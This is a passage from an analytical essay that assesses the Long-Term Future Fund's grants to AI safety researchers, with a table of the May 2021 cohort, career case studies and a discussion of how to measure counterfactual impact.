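Townsend also said the team had originally asked whether an evaluator "reliably" funded the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that nobody could claim to meet this standard, taken literally, so the team instead asked whether there was a clearly better alternative. A fund can pass the second test simply because nobody has good evidence about its rivals. The team found no clear reason to prefer either the LTFF or Longview's fund and recommended both.

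*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed a second evaluation of the LTFF among the next priorities for Giving What We Can's team, but the fund closed before it took place. The team then approached eight potential subjects for a new round of evaluations in this area, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready.

The 2023 recommendation does not extend to the LTFF's successor, which has a different team. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* counts it as a positive sign that the LTFF's managers gave the new fund money they could have distributed themselves. This shows the managers' confidence in their successors, but it is not evidence of results. An evaluation is likely in early 2027. It could examine how the fund chooses grantees, but the oldest grants will be only a few months old, which is too early to judge most of the research.

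### How to design a better review

A funder can follow up every grant it makes without a large staff. Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) covers the two rounds of his own programme, which supports projects in many fields. It lists the first round grant by grant, including grantees who did not reply. Six of the first 24 grants listed had no new update, which is close to the proportion of grants that Sempere could learn little about. Alexander filled some of the gaps from earlier updates, websites and LinkedIn. Some grantees told him that his request had gone to their spam folder, so some of the missing replies had nothing to do with failure.

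In Alexander's earlier review, *ACX Grants Project Updates*, grantees rated their own progress from one to ten, with five meaning "about as well as expected". Self-rating takes little effort, but grantees who hope for another grant have a reason to rate themselves generously. One forum user suggested automatically sending LTFF grantees a form that lists their original plans and asks how well they met them, then having someone check a random sample of the answers.

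Alexander's list also shows why a funder should decide what counts as success before the results arrive. He funded a Seattle campaign for approval voting, which lets people vote for several candidates. The city council responded by putting a rival reform on the ballot, and that reform won. Alexander was unsure whether to call the grant a success. Another team set out to write software for checking drug trials, switched to AI safety after GPT-4 appeared, and did some of its later work at Anthropic. That grant might look like a success to a reviewer who cares about AI, but not to one who wanted better drug trials.

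When a manager approves a grant, they could write down what the grantee should produce, by when, and how likely that is. Adam Gleave's forecast about the Oxford student was a partial example. Forecasts like this are informative mainly in large sets. If a manager gives each of 20 grants a 30% chance of success, about six should succeed. If 15 do, the manager is probably too pessimistic or is choosing projects that are too safe. The manager should also estimate how valuable each success would be, so that large wins don't count the same as small ones.

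The hardest part is finding out what would have happened without the money. The LTFF's changing threshold makes a comparison possible, but only if someone follows up with the applicants it rejected. Some of them will have found another funder, which the review should also record. Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey, so a fund would need to ask permission to contact them on the application form and perhaps pay them to respond.

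Such a comparison needs far more people than Sempere had. Suppose 50% of funded applicants and 30% of similar rejected applicants are doing research in the field after three years. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 30 points either way, so the grants might have made no difference. With 100 in each group, the margin falls to about 13 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the year to March 2023, the LTFF funded hundreds of applications and rejected hundreds more, so a single year's records might have been enough.

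At least two people should rate each outcome independently, where possible without knowing whether the LTFF paid for the work. Grantees could correct factual errors before publication. The fund could then publish totals for each type of grant and keep the individual ratings private, which would address Sempere's worry about hurting people.

EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund, with totals by subject and grant size and an assessment of impact. The reports will also count grants that are too sensitive to list individually. The fund has not said how it will assess impact or whether it will track the applicants it rejects. Its grants are recent enough that the managers could still record what they expect from them before they know the results.

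## Which grantees went on to lead research

Funders have seldom followed up their grantees systematically, but they do name the ones they are proud of. When Bergal stepped down as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in August 2023, she listed seven public grantees that stood out to her as "great":

- Manifold Markets, the forecasting site
- AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research
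- Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest
- David Krueger, an academic who received money for a new lab at Cambridge
- Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher
- the MATS mentoring programme.

Kosoy is the only person on the list whom the fund paid to do alignment research on her own, and she had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the Alignment Forum before her first LTFF grant. Krueger already had a faculty position. The list therefore contains no early-career independent researchers, although many of the more than 400 grants the LTFF had made since the start of 2020 went to such people.

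That is weaker evidence against funding newcomers than it looks. Bergal gave no criteria, and she added a passage on successes after readers of a draft thought she sounded too negative about the fund. Podcasts and training programmes reach many people, so a good one is easier to notice than a good stipend. Someone who received a first grant in 2022 had also had little time to become known.

Oliver Habryka included four of Bergal's seven (Manifold, AXRP, Miles and MATS) among his model grants for Lightspeed that summer. He and Bergal had worked together on the LTFF for three years, so his choices don't independently confirm hers.

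The ARM Fund, which launched in December 2023 to support only work on AI risks, drew its team from the LTFF. The ARM Fund's website listed 12 LTFF grants that this team had recommended, worth about $1.35 million. Three recipients listed as "independent" received a total of $86,100, or about 6% of the money. Only one of them, Arthur Conmy, was doing technical research. The page was meant to show the kind of work the new fund would support, and some of the grants were too recent to have produced much.

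Alexander Turner comes closest to an early-career success on any of these lists. He was a PhD student when the LTFF first funded him in 2019. In the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka called the grants to Turner probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner is also on the ARM Fund's page, but Bergal, who managed the LTFF with Habryka, did not include him in her list of seven that same year.

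### Everyone funded in May 2021

Covering every grant in one round, rather than listing favourites, includes the people who received similar funding and did less with it. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 round is a good candidate because its report names nearly every recipient and more than five years have passed since then.

Thirteen of the 27 grants, totaling $901,314, went to individuals for alignment research or closely related work. Amon Elders and Krueger together received half of that total, and the median grant was $41,869. Four of the 13 are borderline. Tegan McCaslin and an anonymous PhD student worked on AI forecasting, Logan Strohl was developing a method to help researchers with ill-defined questions, and Filan needed technical support for AXRP.

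The table's last column shows whether each person has ever led research, by heading a team, supervising as faculty or setting an agenda for others.

| Grantee | Amount | Purpose | Mentor or institution | Has led research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | $200,000 | Students and computing for a new lab | Cambridge | Yes, when funded |
| David Manheim | $80,000 | Group study of how AI could cause catastrophe | Co-led with Daniel Eth | Yes, when funded |
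| John Wentworth | $35,000 | Tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis | None named | Yes, from late 2021 |
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Theory of avoiding side effects | PhD at Oregon State | Yes, by 2023 |
| Amon Elders | $250,000 | PhD on AI safety | Michael Osborne | Not checked |
| Tegan McCaslin | $80,401 | AI forecasting | None named | Not checked |
| Logan Strohl | $80,000 | Method for ill-defined questions | None named | Not checked |
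| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | Goal-directedness | Evan Hubinger | Not checked |
| Daniel Filan | $5,280 | Podcast production | None named | Not checked |
| David Reber | $3,273 | Demonstration of a cautious AI agent | Michael Cohen | Not checked |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | $2,491 | Paper on the evolution of altruism | Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea | Not checked |
| Anonymous | $33,000 | Learning from human preferences | Established safety organisation | Unknown |
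| Anonymous | $41,869 | PhD with a focus on AI forecasting | Oxford | Unknown |

"Not checked" means only that we did not look up the person's later career. They may still work in the field, and they may be easy to find.

At least four of the 13 grantees (31%) have led research at some point, or at least four of nine (44%) without the four borderline grants. If the seven unchecked people have all led research too, the share of the 13 would be at least 85%. The table can't show what share work in other people's teams or have left the field, because that depends on the same seven people. No one outside the fund will be able to check the two anonymous grantees, who make up 15% of the cohort.

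### The four known leads were not newcomers

Krueger had co-authored three research agendas for the field and helped organise a safety meeting alongside NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Cambridge had appointed him before the LTFF paid the grant, so the grant did not make him a research lead. The money helped him take on students who had missed other funders' deadlines and buy computers for a group that had about two graphics processors per student.

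Adam Gleave, who evaluated the grant, expected a safety lab to save its students six months to a year of catching up on the subject after graduating. He also hoped the lab would recruit people with no connection to effective altruism. Those benefits would show up in the careers of Krueger's students, who don't appear in a table of direct grantees. Krueger has since testified at hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

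Manheim was also already leading research when he applied. His $80,000 grant was for a group of seven researchers, most of whom had other work or no funding for AI safety. They wanted to map the disagreements behind different predictions of AI catastrophe and survey experts about them. Manheim co-led the project with Daniel Eth, one of that round's guest managers, who took no part in the vote. Leading a temporary group is a much smaller job than running a lab, but it meets the definition.

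Wentworth counts as having led research because the LTFF later paid Aysajan Eziz to be his apprentice. Turner is a clearer case, because in 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team he led, covering pay, travel and office space for five people. The team worked on steering vectors, which change how an AI model behaves by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs.

The LTFF paid both Wentworth and his apprentice, and both Turner and his team. A fund that keeps backing someone can make them a research lead even if no outside employer or funder has judged them worth following.

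Three of the four known research leads had received LTFF money before May 2021, and the fourth was a professor. At least five of the 13 people in the cohort were returning grantees. The four leads are therefore weak evidence about first grants to unknown people.

Most of the grantees whose later careers would tell us more about that have not been checked. Hubinger wrote that Carauleanu was "pretty unknown to all of us" when he applied, but funded the paper because he liked the topic, thought Carauleanu and his collaborator were smart, and applied a lower standard to such a small request. Reber wanted to move into more theoretical work, Elders had not settled on a thesis topic, and Shimi was changing fields. Even with complete information, these four people would be a very small sample.

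The definition also misses some useful careers. Filan's work on the podcast AXRP doesn't count as leading research, but it had helped at least one other grantee by 2023. AXRP had 200 to 400 downloads per episode in March 2021, when Filan asked for $5,280 to cover editing, transcription and recording space. Two years later it was on Bergal's list. Habryka, who struggled to follow Kosoy's mathematics, had heard that her interview with Filan was the best place to start.

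Joel Becker, who falls just outside the 13, is another example. He received $42,000 so he could spend three years of an economics PhD researching forecasting instead of teaching. By 2023 he was a Manifund regrantor.

### Turner from first grant to resignation

According to Turner's research page, he began working on low-impact AI in spring 2018, about a year before his first LTFF grant, which was for $30,000. By the time Habryka wrote up that grant, Turner had already shown he could do the work and had collaborated with the safety team at DeepMind, his future employer.

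The fund then gave him $30,000 in 2020, another $30,000 in 2021, and $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group. His four grants from 2019 to 2022 total $121,500, not much more than a typical one-year stipend. For most of that time, he was also training at a university. CHAI played a large part in his training too, since he interned there for several summers and later completed a postdoc.

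In 2023 the LTFF awarded him $220,000 for a year, by far its largest grant to him. He joined Google DeepMind that November. The fund had not yet paid the money when it published its reasons for the grant, so he may not have needed all of it. If he returned part of it, the grant supported him until he started a job, which is what managers hoped for when they funded people like Shimi.

While at Google DeepMind, Turner led a MATS mentoring group called Team Shard. In *Alex Turner*, MATS credits one of his earlier groups, which studied AI agents that solve mazes, with introducing the now-standard technique of steering vectors. Later groups applied similar methods to larger language models. MATS has an interest in praising its own alumni and mentors, but its list shows several groups of new researchers building on Turner's ideas.

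The LTFF supported Turner, funded his team's work on steering vectors and had paid for an earlier round of MATS. A fund that lists each of these grants as a success may be counting the same research three times.

Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, says he objected to a contract that let the US military use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. His own account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), describes a 25-page proposal he wrote for stricter contract terms and oversight. Google signed the contract despite the proposal and a petition he organised, which more than 250 colleagues signed, according to a shorter summary he wrote.

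EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in* (October 2026) called Turner a former Google DeepMind research scientist. At a summit in India, he urged companies to slow their largest training runs.

His case is hard to classify if each grantee is assigned only one outcome. From late 2023 he worked on someone else's team at Google and led his own group at MATS. In June 2026 he was employed at a leading AI company, but in October he was campaigning. The table therefore records whether people have ever led research, which is a more generous test than whether they lead it now.

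### Hobbhahn, Conmy, Ngo and Kosoy

Marius Hobbhahn received $30,103, or about $3,300 a month, for nine months of independent safety research alongside his PhD at a Max Planck research school in Germany. He later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and became its chief executive. He also became a Manifund regrantor, awarding grants himself.

Of these grants, Hobbhahn's looks most like the rare large success that justifies many small failures. But he already had a doctoral place and research training, and the LTFF was not paying him to start an organisation. Apollo needed staff, offices and far more than $30,103, so whoever provided those deserves part of the credit. We can't tell from the stipend's size whether it was important, but it may have been if it gave him time to learn the field and find collaborators.

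Conmy's route was more conventional. The LTFF gave him $52,000 to work on interpretability for six months with Neel Nanda, an established researcher in the subject. On his website, Conmy now describes himself as a research engineer at Google DeepMind, and he and Nanda still write papers together. He seems to have gone from a mentored grant to a job in his mentor's circle, the path many fund managers preferred.

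By the table's definition, Conmy works in another person's team. But he is listed last on a 2026 paper about monitoring Google's Gemini models, after Nanda and five others. In machine learning, the last author often supervised the project. He may therefore lead some research without a job title that shows it, and a count based on titles would miss him.

Richard Ngo had more training and experience than either. Before the Long-Term Future Fund agreed to pay for his PhD in 2020, he had degrees in computer science, philosophy and machine learning and a job as a research engineer at DeepMind. He had also written a long report on why advanced AI might threaten humanity, which Bergal thought was the best statement of the argument she knew.

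The LTFF funded Ngo's PhD because he had missed the deadline for university funding and would otherwise have had to wait a year for the next one. If the university would have funded him then, the effect of the grant was to start his PhD a year sooner, at a cost of up to $150,000. Ngo had agreed to return some of the money if he found other support, which would lower that cost.

A year's difference could be valuable because Bergal expected Ngo to do mostly engineering if he stayed at DeepMind, and she wanted him to work on the philosophy of AI full-time. A year's delay might also have led him to drop the idea. But by the fund's own account, the grant shouldn't be credited with everything he did afterwards.

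Kosoy continued to do much the same work with more secure funding. The LTFF first gave her $100,000 in November 2020. In 2023 it gave her another $100,000 to cover half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. This gave her roughly $100,000 a year for two years instead of the usual one.

Whether Kosoy counts as a research lead depends on whether anyone else was being paid to pursue her research agenda. Habryka's 2023 write-up mentions no such people, and he had not found anyone who could explain the work to him straightforwardly. She had set her own direction long before the LTFF supported her, so the grants did not turn a beginner into a leader. They probably let her spend more time on the work, which is valuable if her supporters are right about its importance.

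The write-ups of these four grants do not include the recipients' own estimates of what they would have done without the money. Bryce Cai's estimate for Coefficient Giving, that he would have moved into the field several months later, is a useful model. It is much more informative than a general statement of gratitude because it allows for other causes and gives a specific delay, so readers can judge whether it is plausible.

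### Why a good career does not prove a good grant

Fund managers try to choose people who will do well, so if many of their grantees later lead research, the managers may simply be good at recognising talent. Suppose a fund supports ten applicants who each have a 60% chance of leading research without a grant and a 70% chance with one. On average, seven will lead research, and the grant will have made the difference for one of them. The fund can truthfully name all seven on its website, but nobody will know which one needed the grant.

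The applicants in the May 2021 round often had other options. The LTFF expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to want to support Krueger too, and arranged for the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to him to go back to the LTFF. Reber reduced his request after finding money elsewhere. Rebecca Kagan observed that managers were much more likely to fund people they already knew, which makes the problem worse because well-connected applicants also have better chances with other funders and employers.

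Kagan's point applies more to some grantees than to others. Carauleanu had no reputation with the managers and perhaps fewer alternatives, so even $2,491 might have changed what he did next. Or it might have paid for a paper he would have written anyway in his spare time. His later career would not show which happened.

The May 2021 report also doesn't include any rejected applicants to compare with the 13 grantees. At least 31% of the grantees went on to lead research, which would be unimpressive if a third of the rejected applicants had done the same. If almost none had, the grants would look better, although some of the difference would still be due to the managers picking stronger candidates.

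The cohort is also too small for a precise rate. If a full check found that five of the 13 (38%) had led research, the long-run rate for similar grantees could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 64%.

The 13 grants totaled $901,314, or about $225,000 for each of the four known leads. Excluding Krueger and Manheim, who were already leading research, doubles that figure to about $450,000. It would then fall to about $300,000 if one more lead were found among the unchecked people. These figures don't show what it costs to produce a research lead, because the grants may not have caused the careers and others also paid for them.

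Oregon State, CHAI, the LTFF, MATS and Google DeepMind, for example, all supported Turner at some stage. Some of that support may have been replaceable, and some may have mattered only because of earlier support. If the LTFF had refused him in 2019, he might have carried on with his university pay, or had less time for the work that impressed CHAI. Each supporter can reasonably say that it helped, but they cannot all take full credit for the result.

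Even a complete record of which grantees went on to lead research would not show whether the research was good. Habryka valued the grants to Turner highly, although he disagreed with much of the research. He also regretted the very formal presentation of Turner's theorems on power-seeking AI, which had led people to read too much into them, and he thought Turner regretted it too.

A researcher who pursues a poor idea alone wastes one stipend, but a lead with the same idea may also waste five other people's time. A person who does careful work in someone else's team may contribute more than either. Funders still have good reason to care about leads, because the field has been short of mentors. Gleave considered this shortage when he supported Krueger's lab, and warned that the lab could matter much less than expected if mentors became plentiful. Even so, he thought the grant was barely worth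 making for its short-term benefits alone.
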